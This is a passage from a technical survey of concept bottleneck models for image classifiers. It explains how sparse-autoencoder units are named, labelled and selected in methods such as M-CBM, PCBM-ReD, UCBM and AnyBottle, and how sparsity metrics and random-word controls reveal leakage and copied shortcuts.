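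Rao and colleagues also tested the names on scene photographs with labelled attributes, using the attribute list as the vocabulary. The overlap between the units' detections and the labels (Jaccard index) was 18.3%. Comparing the images with the attribute names directly in CLIP's space gave 22.0%, so using the units reduced the overlap somewhat, though the SAE had not been trained for this dataset.

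The nearest-word rule always returns a word, even if none fits. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) measures how often the match is good. Its SAE has 6,144 units and learns to rebuild each CLIP embedding several times, first from the few largest unit scores and then from more and more of them. This encourages the largest scores to represent coarse concepts and the others to add detail.

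Zaigrajew and colleagues allowed only one word per unit and accepted it only if its cosine similarity to the unit was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the second-best word. Of the 6,144 units, 237 had a best word above the threshold, and 140 met all the criteria. An SAE of the same kind with four times as many units had 259 above the threshold and 121 that met all the criteria, so the larger dictionary did not produce more units with a clear one-word name.

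The type of SAE matters more. An SAE of the same size that keeps only the 64 largest scores had 238 units that passed all the tests. SAEs with the kind of sparsity penalty that DN-CBM uses had 97 such units at the strongest penalty and 8 at the weakest. Rao and colleagues chose the weakest penalty they tried for DN-CBM, but they used a different CLIP model and vocabulary, so these counts do not apply directly to DN-CBM.

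A unit can fail the tests and still have a clear meaning. A unit for blue things might fail because the vocabulary also contains "blau" and "bleu", and a unit for arch bridges might fail because its name needs two words. The SAE also subtracts a constant vector from every embedding, and the threshold of 0.42 depends on whether the same vector is subtracted from the word embeddings. When Zaigrajew and colleagues did this, the highest similarities dropped to between 0.15 and 0.2, although more than 95% of the words kept the same closest unit. The low counts therefore show that the nearest word is often a doubtful name, but most units may still be meaningful.

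### Describing the images that activate a unit

PCBM-ReD, the method in *Concepts from Representations*, bases each unit's name on the 20 training images with the highest scores for that unit. A multimodal version of Meta's Llama 3.2 describes each image. A first prompt usually asks for the category and the visual features that point to it, and a second asks for a summary of the appearance that does not name the category. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then proposes ten candidate concepts based on what the 20 descriptions have in common.

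A language model also scores each candidate from 1 to 10, and PCBM-ReD keeps those that score above 6. The model is instructed to favour visible features that distinguish the classes and to avoid shortcuts such as an unrelated background. But it is given only the task and the phrases, so its scores reflect how useful a phrase would be, regardless of whether it describes the unit. If a unit fires for open sea and the backbone uses this to recognise puffins, the filter would probably reject "open sea", and the user would not learn that the backbone relies on it.

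Like captions, the descriptions may mention features that are typical of a species but hidden in the photograph. However, PCBM-ReD's names do not have to describe the units correctly, because the method uses the units only to generate candidate phrases. CLIP's text embeddings of the phrases become the new concept directions. A greedy search picks the phrases that together best reconstruct the image embeddings, and orthogonal matching pursuit then computes their scores. The model averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. But it uses hundreds of active phrases per image, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the phrases are good concepts.

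### Adding images that do not activate it

Images that strongly activate a unit often share several features. Twenty photographs of seabirds with orange beaks may also share white bellies and a background of water, so the photographs alone don't show which feature the unit detects. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds images for contrast. Its system, M-CBM, takes its concepts from an ordinary image classifier, which has no text encoder, so the nearest-word rule would not work.

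M-CBM first removes units that almost never fire and contribute little to the classifier's predictions. OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4.1 then names each remaining unit from ten images that strongly activate it, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it at all. Of the non-activating images, five are random and five are as similar as possible to the activating ones. For example, if the activating images show seabirds with orange beaks over water and the similar ones show seabirds with black beaks over the same water, "orange beak" is a better name than "water". The prompt forbids class names, and M-CBM merges concepts whose names mean nearly the same thing.

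The highlighting can cause errors. On photographs of skin lesions, some names described skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 treated the marks over the skin around a mole as part of the concept. The selected images also leave out those that activate the unit weakly, so the name describes only what activates it strongly.

The concept list also depends on which model generates the names. De Santis and colleagues repeated the process on the same classifiers with InternVL3.5, an open-source multimodal model. Its names were more generic and more alike, so more of them merged. The bird model had 195 concepts instead of 278, and the ImageNet model had 1,768 instead of 2,648. The researchers also changed the text encoder that compares the names but kept the same cut-off for merging, which may account for some of the drop.

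### Testing a name by changing the image

Two features that usually occur together are hard to separate, even with contrasting photographs. Agentic naming addresses this with experiments. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses MAIA, an automated agent that can generate or edit images to test what a unit responds to.

For example, if a unit's strongest images all show red fire engines, the agent might start with the name "fire engine". It could then recolour an engine blue and generate an image of a red postbox. If the blue engine still activates the unit and the postbox does not, the agent keeps the name. If only the postbox activates it, "red" is a better name. If both activate it weakly, the unit may respond to the combination. Schrodi and colleagues used edited photographs of chainsaws and ostriches in the same way, although people chose the edits.

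These tests give more direct evidence of what causes a unit to fire than a collection of photographs does. They still depend on the quality of the edits, since recolouring a vehicle can also change its reflections or surroundings. The agent can rule out only the alternatives it tries.

Testing a whole dictionary this way would take too many resources, so AnyBottle selects the concepts a task needs before naming any. Stammer and colleagues describe the result as a few dozen concepts, though the average over their six image datasets was 145. They argue that MAIA identifies a unit's meaning better than image-text similarity does, but they leave verification of its names to future work and recommend that a person check them. A correctly named concept can still be a poor reason for a prediction, as when a model uses "snow" as a shortcut for recognising huskies.

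### From names to training labels

De Santis and colleagues treat a name for an SAE unit as "only a hypothesis" about what the unit does, so they use the name to label images and then train a new concept layer on those labels, rather than attaching the name to the unit itself.

For each concept, M-CBM selects up to 500 images from the top of the unit's activation range and an equal number that do not activate the unit. Half of the non-activating images are random and half resemble the activating ones. M-CBM spreads the selection across classes so that a concept does not simply stand for one class. GPT-4.1 receives the images in grids of 25, together with the concept's name and a reference grid of the 25 images that activate the unit most strongly, and marks the concept as present or absent in each image. An image that strongly activates the unit can still be labeled "absent" if the named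 feature isn't visible.

The result is about 1,000 labels per concept. On ImageNet, this covers less than 0.1% of the images for any one concept, so the new layer has to learn from an incomplete table. If $z_{ik}$ is the label for concept $k$ in image $i$ and $\hat z_{ik}$ is the predicted probability, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega}\Bigl[z_{ik}\log \hat z_{ik}+(1-z_{ik})\log(1-\hat z_{ik})\Bigr],$$

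where $\Omega$ contains only the labelled pairs. A prediction of 0.8 adds about 0.22 to the sum if the label is "present", 1.61 if it is "absent" and nothing if there is no label. M-CBM also gives extra weight to the rarer of the two labels. The backbone stays frozen, and a sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the new scores.

Naming costs about $0.02 per concept and annotation about $0.14, which comes to roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. Annotation takes about two minutes per concept. This is far cheaper than the millions of human judgements behind the bird dataset's attributes, but the labels are not very reliable. De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 293 of those attributes, on 25 photographs each, and compared the answers with the human labels:

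| What GPT-4.1 receives | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Grid of 25 images, name only | 65.9% |
| Grid of 25 images, name and reference images | 69.5% |
| One image at a time, name and reference images | 74.0% |

The human labels are noisy too, so some of the disagreements may not be GPT-4.1's mistakes. Labelling one image at a time would raise the cost of annotating ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250.

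Reference images improve the labels but could also teach GPT-4.1 the wrong feature. To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced 5 of the 25 reference images with photographs that showed a different attribute instead. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the original attribute as present in 23.2% of the test images that showed the other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negative images. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only one such test image for each of 293 attributes, the experiment could easily miss an effect of several percentage points. It also contaminated only a fifth of the reference images, whereas if a unit responds to both orange beaks and water, nearly all of its reference images may show water.

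### How well the new layer predicts its concepts

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with VLG-CBM, which takes its phrases from a language model and labels images with GroundingDINO, an object detector that accepts text. The original VLG-CBM checks for a phrase only in images of the classes the phrase was written for, so its labels contain information about the class. The researchers therefore used a class-agnostic version that checks every image for every phrase.

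The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the average over all concepts, called the macro average, with the average for the worst tenth in brackets.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-agnostic VLG-CBM | 62.0% (45.6%) | 73.4% (52.9%) | Too expensive to run |
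| M-CBM with GPT-4.1 | 90.0% (79.1%) | 80.6% (67.0%) | 88.9% (78.4%) |
| M-CBM with InternVL3.5 | 74.5% (58.1%) | 74.4% (56.5%) | 71.0% (59.3%) |

De Santis and colleagues expected concepts from the backbone to be easier to learn than a language model's guesses, which for skin lesions included "warm to the touch". But they caution that each method is scored on its own machine-generated labels. A high score shows that the labels are consistent and learnable, but the layer may not have learned the intended concept. If the object detector labels images almost at random, no concept layer can predict its labels well.

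When InternVL3.5 replaces GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, M-CBM loses more than half of its lead over VLG-CBM on the birds and most of it on the skin lesions, even though the backbones and SAE units stay the same. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from GPT-4.1 rather than from the source of the concepts.

M-CBM's choice of images probably raises its scores too. Its labelled images, including those in the test data, either activate a unit strongly or do not activate it at all. The new layer uses the same backbone features as the unit, so it should separate these two groups more easily than images from a random sample. The similar-looking negative images make the task harder, but the sample still lacks images that activate the unit only weakly.

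### Whether the scores still describe the backbone

The systems differ in what computes the score that the user finally reads:

| System | Basis for the name | What computes the final score |
|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | Nearest word in CLIP's space | The original SAE unit |
| PCBM-ReD | Descriptions of the top 20 images | A decomposition into CLIP's text embeddings |
| M-CBM | Ten activating and ten non-activating images | A new layer trained on GPT-4.1's labels |
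| AnyBottle | Experiments with generated or edited images | The original SAE unit, rescaled |

A wrong name in DN-CBM or AnyBottle misdescribes the score, but the score still measures something that the SAE found in the backbone. M-CBM retrains the scores to match labels based on the names, so they should fit their names better but may no longer measure what the units did.

Suppose a unit responds to a black mask across a bird's eyes and also to bare branches, and GPT-4.1 names it "black mask across eyes". If the labelled images include masked birds without branches and unmasked birds on branches, the new layer can learn to ignore the branches. The score becomes a better measure of the mask, which helps a person who wants to correct the score. But if the original classifier also relied on the branches, the new explanation no longer shows that reliance. This matters because De Santis and colleagues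 want M-CBM to serve as an interpretable approximation of the original classifier.

If masks and branches nearly always occur together in the labelled images, the new layer can keep using both, leaving the name as misleading as before. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that concept prediction "remains a black-box" even though the final layer is readable.

The new layer also doesn't have to use the backbone feature that a concept was named after. M-CBM's ImageNet backbone produces 2,048 numbers per image. With that many inputs, a linear layer can generally fit any set of labels on 1,000 images, even random ones. The scores on test images show that M-CBM did more than fit its training labels, but the layer can still combine features in ways that no SAE unit did. Comparing the new scores with the original units' activations on unseen images, including images that activate the units only weakly,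 would show how far the concepts have moved from those units. If the two disagree often, the concept reflects how GPT-4.1 interpreted the name more than the feature that the SAE extracted.

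## Choosing a small concept set and limiting leakage

With enough concepts, a bottleneck hardly restricts the classifier at all. Suppose a backbone describes each bird with two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and an ordinary linear classifier computes the crow's total as $3z_1-z_2$. Someone then builds a CBM from two words that have nothing to do with birds, "pizza" and "ladder", and the concept layer happens to compute the scores

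$$p=2z_1+z_2,\qquad l=z_1+z_2 .$$

Since $4p-5l=3z_1-z_2$, the CBM reproduces the crow's total exactly, and its explanation is that crows have a lot of pizza and not much ladder.

This is the linearity problem again. It arises whenever the concept layer computes at least $n$ linearly independent scores from a backbone's $n$ features. Random directions are almost always linearly independent, which is why random words did about as well as real phrases in Yan and colleagues' longer lists. De Santis and colleagues cite evidence that about $n/2$ concepts can be enough to cause it, probably because a classifier needs only the part of the features that separates the classes. M-CBM's concept lists are long enough for this to be a concern, with 278 concepts for 512 backbone features in its bird model and 2,648 concepts for 2,048 features in its ImageNet model.

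Rebuilding features this way requires combining many concepts. With "pizza" alone, the crow's total could only be a multiple of $2z_1+z_2$, which would rank many birds differently. A score that measures something distinctive about crows could do much better by itself. Limiting the number of concepts behind each decision therefore makes informative concepts more useful relative to arbitrary ones.

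### How a penalty sets weights to zero

The usual way to impose this limit is a sparse linear classifier, in which most weights are exactly zero. M-CBM rescales each concept's raw scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a concept cannot gain influence cheaply by having large scores. It then minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(\hat y_i,y_i)+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert_1\right].$$

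The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The bracketed term is the elastic-net penalty, which combines the sum of the squared weights, $\lVert W\rVert_2^2$, with the sum of their absolute values, $\lVert W\rVert_1$.

The absolute-value terms make some weights exactly zero. They add the same penalty for every unit of weight, so if raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 lowers the cross-entropy by less than $0.01\lambda\alpha$, the weight stays at zero. A squared penalty is negligible near zero, so it shrinks weights without making them zero.

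The squared term matters mainly when two concepts are near-duplicates, such as "black wings" and "dark wings". The sum of absolute values is the same whether one concept has a weight of 2 or each has a weight of 1, but half the sum of squares is 2 with a single weight and 1 with the weight shared. The squared term therefore favours sharing the weight. M-CBM and UCBM both use $\alpha=0.99$, which puts nearly all the emphasis on the absolute values. De Santis and colleagues then adjust $\lambda$ until the model reaches the sparsity they want.

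### Two ways to count concepts

A larger $\lambda$ usually lowers accuracy, so it is only fair to compare two CBMs at the same sparsity. The developers of VLG-CBM proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC) for this purpose. It is the average number of nonzero weights per class,

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\{W_{k,r}\neq0\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $K$ the number of concepts.

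De Santis and colleagues object that NEC restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With seven types of skin lesion, an NEC of 5 lets at most 35 concepts influence the predictions. But a class that varies widely between photographs, such as pineapples that may be peeled or growing in a field, may need many concepts overall, even though each photograph needs only a few. NEC also counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 3.

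They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which measures contributions to individual decisions. If $g_k(x_i)$ is the raw score of concept $k$ for image $i$, its contribution to class $r$ is

$$u_{k,r}^{(i)}=\bigl|g_k(x_i)\,W_{k,r}\bigr| .$$

For each image $i$ and class $r$, let $m_{ir}$ be the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share $\tau$ of the total. NCC is the average of these numbers over all images and classes,

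$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{C}m_{ir}.$$

For example, suppose five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 to a decision. The total is 10, so 95% coverage requires 9.5. The three largest contributions add up to 9 and the fourth brings the sum to 9.5, so this decision needs four concepts. All five have nonzero weights, so NEC would be five. With $\tau=1$ the two measures agree if no raw score is exactly zero.

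Taking absolute values keeps large positive and negative contributions from cancelling out in NCC. In the pizza example, if a bird has $p=3$ and $l=2$, the contributions to the crow's total are $+12$ and $-10$. They sum to 2, but NCC counts both.

NCC is averaged over all classes, so an NCC of 5 does not guarantee that five concepts explain the predicted class. For any given image in ImageNet, 999 of the 1,000 classes in the average are ones the model did not predict. De Santis and colleagues note that one can also compute NCC for the predicted class alone, though their results use the average.

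Their main experiments use $\tau=0.95$, which makes an NCC of 5 a looser limit than an NEC of 5. On the skin lesions, switching from NEC to NCC raised the number of concepts with nonzero weight from 29 to 47 and accuracy from 69.38% to 72.75%. On the birds, where 200 classes already allow a large vocabulary, the number of concepts rose from 253 to 271 and accuracy from 72.54% to 73.70%. Results at an NEC of 5 are therefore not directly comparable with results at an NCC of 5.

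### What happens with random words

To find out how much accuracy comes from the concepts' meanings, De Santis and colleagues trained CBMs on the bird dataset with meaningless concepts. They replaced each concept name with the word "bird" and a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza". Including "bird" made the labelling model more likely to mark the phrase as present in at least some photographs. They then labelled the images and trained the models in the usual way.

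With random words as concepts, the original VLG-CBM came close to the black-box model's accuracy at an NCC of only about 1.5. This happened because it used class-conditioned annotation, in which the object detector looks for a phrase only in images of the classes that the phrase belongs to. If "bird pizza" belongs to the crow, every photograph with a positive label for it shows a crow, whatever the detector responds to. A concept layer that learns to predict this label learns to recognise crows, and one or two such concepts are enough to identify the species. Sparsity does not prevent this leakage, because each concept score already contains class information.

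When the detector looked for every phrase in every image, accuracy fell considerably for both real and random concepts, and real concepts did slightly better than random ones at low NCC. M-CBM, which does not tie concepts to classes, had a clearer advantage over its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5. From an NCC of about 10, random words did about as well as M-CBM's real concepts, apparently because the classifier can combine arbitrary scores into useful ones when each decision has that many contributions.

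A low NCC does not eliminate leakage. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that random words still give much higher accuracy than chance, which would be 0.5% for 200 species. In M-CBM's random-word version, the researchers also left out the reference images that normally accompany each name, because these would have revealed the original concept. The advantage of real concepts over random words therefore reflects the names and the reference images together.

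### M-CBM's accuracy at matched sparsity

The table gives the test accuracy of three CBMs at an NCC of 5, with the average over NCCs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 in brackets. The skin lesions come from the ISIC 2018 dataset, in which some types are much more common than others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so rare types count as much as common ones.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Skin lesions, balanced | ImageNet |
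|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 76.67% | 79.37% | 75.37% | 76.15% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% (71.09%) | 61.44% (67.55%) | 64.29% (67.30%) | 62.20% (69.08%) |
| Class-agnostic VLG-CBM | 69.12% (72.25%) | 64.55% (72.61%) | 64.63% (70.80%) | Too expensive to run |
| M-CBM | 73.70% (74.18%) | 72.75% (75.51%) | 70.14% (71.54%) | 72.18% (73.64%) |

For the birds, five of the six NCC levels in the average are in the range where random words do about as well as real concepts, so the results at an NCC of 5 are more informative about the concepts. At that level, M-CBM was 4.6 points ahead of VLG-CBM on the birds and 10 points ahead of Label-free CBM on ImageNet, but still 3 to 7 points less accurate than the black-box models. DN-CBM, which can only use CLIP backbones, had the lowest accuracy at this level on all three datasets.

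M-CBM's advantage depends partly on GPT-4.1, which names and labels its concepts. When De Santis and colleagues used InternVL3.5 instead, accuracy on ImageNet at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76%, below Label-free CBM. Accuracy on the birds fell only to 71.40%, and their average over the six NCC levels barely changed, from 74.18% to 74.02%. Yet the concept layer predicted InternVL3.5's bird concepts much less well than GPT-4.1's. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the birds and skin lesions may be more prone to leakage, because separating fewer classes takes less information.

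A short explanation can be a poor one if it relies mainly on concepts the model did not detect, and NCC counts their contributions the same as any others. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, M-CBM's three largest contributions came from a black mask across the eyes, a grey body with white underparts, and white bars on grey wings. The class-agnostic VLG-CBM also predicted the right species, but its four largest contributions came from concepts it did not detect: red shoulders, a stocky body, a large black spider and a small blue-green body.

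Still, the cause of a mistake is easier to find when only a few concepts contribute to a prediction. M-CBM misclassified one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, largely because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero changed the prediction to the correct class.

### UCBM selects concepts for each image

A model can have few nonzero weights per class and use thousands of concepts for each image, because different classes use different concepts. Schrodi and colleagues count a concept as active for an image if its score is nonzero and it has a nonzero weight for at least one class. By this count, Label-free CBM used an average of 4,238 concepts per ImageNet photograph. VLG-CBM used 3,019, although it averaged only 5 nonzero weights per class (NEC = 5).

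UCBM reduces this number with a gate between the concept scores and the classifier. The version that Schrodi and colleagues prefer is

$$\pi(x)=\mathrm{TopK}_k\bigl(s(x)-o\bigr),$$

where $s(x)$ holds the cosine similarities between the image's features and the concepts, and $o$ holds a learned offset for each concept. The gate keeps the $k$ largest differences and sets the rest to zero. The offset allows for concepts that have fairly high similarities to almost every image. Suppose three concepts have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and offsets of 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.25, so a gate with $k=2$ removes the concept with the highest similarity.

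Schrodi and colleagues also tried two gates that do not fix the number of active concepts in advance. One subtracts the offset from each similarity and sets negative results to zero. The other leaves similarities above the offset unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Both need an extra penalty to keep the number of active concepts low, whereas $k$ controls it directly.

| Dataset | Available concepts | Active per image with the TopK gate | Accuracy without a gate | Accuracy with the TopK gate |
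|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 42 | 79.80% | 79.32% |
| Birds | 200 | 64 | 75.15% | 74.96% |
| Places365 | 1,825 | 162 | 52.41% | 51.20% |

The gate removed most of the concepts from each decision and lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points. UCBM was more accurate than VLG-CBM on ImageNet but about half a point less accurate on the other two datasets. The comparison is hard to interpret because VLG-CBM's class-conditioned labels let it do well even with random words as concepts, at least on the bird dataset.

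Schrodi and colleagues ran their own control, replacing the discovered directions with random ones. As they lowered $k$, accuracy fell quickly with the random directions but stayed high with the discovered ones. The gate therefore makes it harder to rebuild the features from arbitrary directions.

However, this control does not separate useful visual parts from directions that simply identify a class, because both keep working when $k$ is small. A concept that means "goldfish" is the most efficient explanation for the class "goldfish", so limiting the number of concepts can favour concepts that restate the label. Schrodi and colleagues found that early versions of UCBM relied too much on a single concept. They added dropout, which randomly switches concepts off during training, so that the classifier learns to use several. This should discourage reliance on class detectors, but it also works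 against having as few concepts as possible.

### PCBM-ReD selects phrases that rebuild the embeddings

PCBM-ReD chooses one set of phrases for the whole dataset and uses no class labels to do so. As *Concepts from Representations* describes the method, it looks for the set $\mathcal C$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\beta_i}\bigl\lVert I_i-R(\mathcal C)^{\top}\beta_i\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $I_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, the rows of $R(\mathcal C)$ are the text embeddings of the phrases, and $\beta_i$ holds the amounts of each phrase that best rebuild the image. Testing every possible set would take too long, so a greedy search starts with one phrase and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the total error most. It skips any phrase whose embedding is an exact combination of those already chosen.

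This rule excludes exact redundancy but not near-synonyms. Suppose "black wings" has the embedding $(1,0)$, "dark wings" has $(0.96,0.28)$ and "long bill" has $(0,1)$. The two wing phrases are linearly independent, and 3.57 times "dark wings" minus 3.43 times "black wings" equals "long bill". A set with only the wing phrases can therefore reconstruct the embedding of a long-billed bird perfectly, even though neither phrase describes the bill. LaBo's selection has a separate term that rewards variety, but the reconstruction error does not.

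Once PCBM-ReD has its phrases, orthogonal matching pursuit finds the amounts $w_{ij}$ for each image. A linear classifier then works on the rebuilt embedding $\hat I_i=\sum_j w_{ij}c_j$, where $c_j$ is the embedding of phrase $j$. Because everything is linear, the class totals are

$$V^{\top}\hat I_i+b=\sum_j w_{ij}\,(V^{\top}c_j)+b ,$$

where $V$ and $b$ are the classifier's learned weights and constants. The amounts $w_{ij}$ serve as concept scores, and $V^{\top}c_j$ gives the weights of phrase $j$ for all the classes. These weights are generally not zero. The method limits the number of nonzero scores per image instead.

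*Concepts from Representations* tested the selection method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset. The method beat random sampling and clustering at every set size, most clearly for small sets. Average accuracy was reasonable with 50 phrases and improved little beyond about 300. Computing the concept scores with the decomposition also gave much higher accuracy than using CLIP's similarities.

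The main results use far more concepts, with at least 650 nonzero scores per image. The CLIP embeddings in these experiments have 768 numbers, so 650 independent phrases can rebuild almost all of an embedding, whatever the phrases mean. The zero-shot results suggest that this happens. When the classifier used class names but no labelled images, its accuracy on the rebuilt embeddings was within 0.3 points of its accuracy on the originals on all 11 datasets. The decomposition therefore preserves CLIP's information, but random words might do the same. The paper does not report accuracy at a fixed NEC or NCC, so its results cannot be compared with M-CBM's at an NCC of 5.

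### AnyBottle selects concepts that explain a teacher

AnyBottle (Stammer et al.) selects concepts by comparing a small CBM, the student, with a black-box model, the teacher. The teacher is a two-layer network on the features of a frozen CLIP-based backbone, and the student is a linear classifier on the concepts selected so far. The candidate concepts come from an SAE with 8,192 units. Each unit has an activation at every image patch, and AnyBottle uses the highest one as the unit's concept score for that image.

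Each round begins by measuring what the current concepts fail to explain. Let $Y_T$ be a table of the teacher's outputs, with one row per image and one column per class. Let $H$ hold the scores of the selected concepts and a column of ones. Least squares finds the weights $B$ that best predict the teacher's outputs from $H$, and the residual $R$ is what remains,

$$B=\arg\min_{M}\lVert Y_T-HM\rVert_F^2,\qquad R=Y_T-HB .$$

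The column of ones accounts for the teacher's average output. Without it, a unit that is active in almost every image could seem informative simply because it matches that average.

AnyBottle then looks for places where the teacher and student differ. It takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and uses gradients to find the patches that most affect the teacher's output for the correct class. For the student, it assigns each concept's contribution to the patch where that concept is most active. Patches that are important for the teacher's output but not the student's are blind spots. The SAE units with the highest activation in these blind spots become candidates if they appear in at least three images. AnyBottle ranks the candidates by $\delta_j\log(1+n_j)$, where $\delta_j$ is the average activation of unit $j$ and $n_j$ is the number of images it appears in, and keeps the top 30.

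For example, if the teacher recognises a chainsaw partly by its chain and the student uses only the handle, the patches on the chain are a blind spot. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, AnyBottle added a unit for toothed chains in round 11. In round 15, it added one for small spheres, which helped it recognise golf balls.

The score that decides among the candidates is

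$$s_j=\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert_2}{\lVert c_j\rVert_2+\epsilon},$$

where $c_j$ lists the activations of unit $j$ over all images and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the residual for "chainsaw" is $1$ on two photographs of chainsaws and $-1$ on two other photographs. A unit that has an activation of 1 on the chainsaws and 0 elsewhere scores $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$. A unit that is equally active on one of the other photographs as well scores only $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, and a unit that is equally active on all four scores 0. Dividing by the length of $c_j$ prevents a unit from winning just because its activations are large.

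The unit with the highest score joins the set, and the student trains again. The search stops when the student's validation accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when no suitable candidate remains, or after a maximum number of rounds. It also stops if neither that accuracy nor the share of the teacher's output that the concepts explain has improved for some time.

### Using only the first few concepts

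The order of selection lets AnyBottle use fewer concepts for easy images. In nested dropout, each training step draws a random number $l$, keeps the first $l$ selected concepts and sets the rest to zero. The classifier has to predict the true label from these $l$ concepts, so it learns to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list. For a new image, AnyBottle can add concepts in order and stop as soon as the classifier is confident enough.

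In the examples from Stammer and colleagues, two active concepts were enough for more than 90% confidence that one photograph showed a gorilla, and three were enough for a boxer dog. For a photograph of a polar bear, 14 were needed to reach 95%. The number of concepts in an explanation shows how hard the image was for this classifier, but not how reliable the answer is, because a confident prediction can still be wrong.

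### Results on six image datasets

Stammer and colleagues compare each student with a teacher on the same backbone. The table shows the difference in balanced accuracy between student and teacher, in percentage points, for the full method and for a version that selects concepts at random.

| Dataset | AnyBottle: concepts | AnyBottle: difference from teacher | Random selection: concepts | Random selection: difference from teacher |
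|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |
| Average | 145 | −0.4 | 231 | −2.1 |

AnyBottle stayed close to the teacher with far fewer concepts than a linear classifier on all the active SAE units. On five of the datasets, the linear classifier used 16 to 60 times as many. AnyBottle also used fewer concepts than Label-free CBM, DN-CBM, UCBM and another earlier CBM on all but one dataset. Stammer and colleagues found similar reductions on text.

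In the ablation, each part of the search helped keep the concept set small. Removing the prefiltering of candidates raised the average from 145 concepts to 166. Also removing the search for blind spots raised it to 191, and fully random selection raised it to 231. The selected concepts also became less consistent at each step, meaning that the image regions that activated them most had less in common.

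Leaving out ISIC-7, the average accuracy difference from the teacher was about −0.1 points for both AnyBottle and random selection. Random selection needed an average of 192 SAE units to reach this accuracy, while AnyBottle needed 85. On these datasets, careful selection made the concept list shorter and more consistent but did not improve average accuracy.

A shorter list can still include concepts that restate the label. For four datasets, including Flowers-102, AnyBottle starts with one class-specific concept per class before its usual search. Up to 102 of the 166 flower concepts could therefore have been chosen because they identify a single kind of flower. Stammer and colleagues do not report NEC or NCC for their models or test them with random words, so their leakage is hard to compare with M-CBM's.

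The AnyBottle paper argues that leakage is limited because each concept has only one nonnegative score, but a graded score can still carry more information than whether a concept is present. With scores reduced to present or absent, AnyBottle needed more concepts on every dataset, including 90 instead of 34 on Imagenette and 335 instead of 166 on Flowers-102. This suggests that AnyBottle can use fewer concepts partly because each graded score carries more information. Some of that extra information may be legitimate, such as how clearly a feature is visible.

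### Skin lesions and copied shortcuts

AnyBottle was least successful at making a small bottleneck on ISIC-7, where it selected 447 concepts for seven classes even with an SAE fine-tuned for the task. The backbone's embedding has only 512 dimensions, so the bottleneck is nearly as large as the representation it is meant to simplify. The student needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy, compared with 27 or fewer on Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20.

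Stammer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and a weak, noisy teacher. The validation set is also small and unbalanced, which makes it hard to know when to stop the search. When they allowed a larger gap between student and teacher, the search stopped at an average of 404 concepts. The difference from the teacher grew from −3.1 to −8.8 points on the validation images, but only from −2.2 to −2.5 on the test images, so the validation results greatly overstated how much the last 43 concepts helped.

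A strong teacher causes a different problem, since AnyBottle selects concepts that explain the teacher's predictions, whether or not those predictions rely on relevant features. If the teacher recognises a type of lesion by the surrounding skin, images where the student doesn't use that skin will have large residuals. The search then treats the skin as a blind spot and adds a concept for it. The student now uses the same shortcut as the teacher, which improves its accuracy on test images with the same bias.

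Among the ISIC-7 concepts that Stammer and colleagues show, one represents fine dark hairs and another represents the texture of healthy pale skin, but neither describes a lesion. These concepts may legitimately help the classifier, but a dermatologist would want to know why the model uses them. Stammer and colleagues argue that a compact list makes such concepts easier to find and remove. Reviewing the 34 concepts on Imagenette is realistic, but reviewing 447 would be a lot of work, and a copied shortcut could do the most harm in classifying skin lesions.

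## Concepts discovered inside language models

Image classifiers with concept lists written by GPT-3 used its phrases but none of its internal features. A language model can also be the backbone. It then turns each token of a text, usually a word or part of a word, into a hidden state, a vector that depends on the token and its context. The concepts are directions in the space of these vectors.

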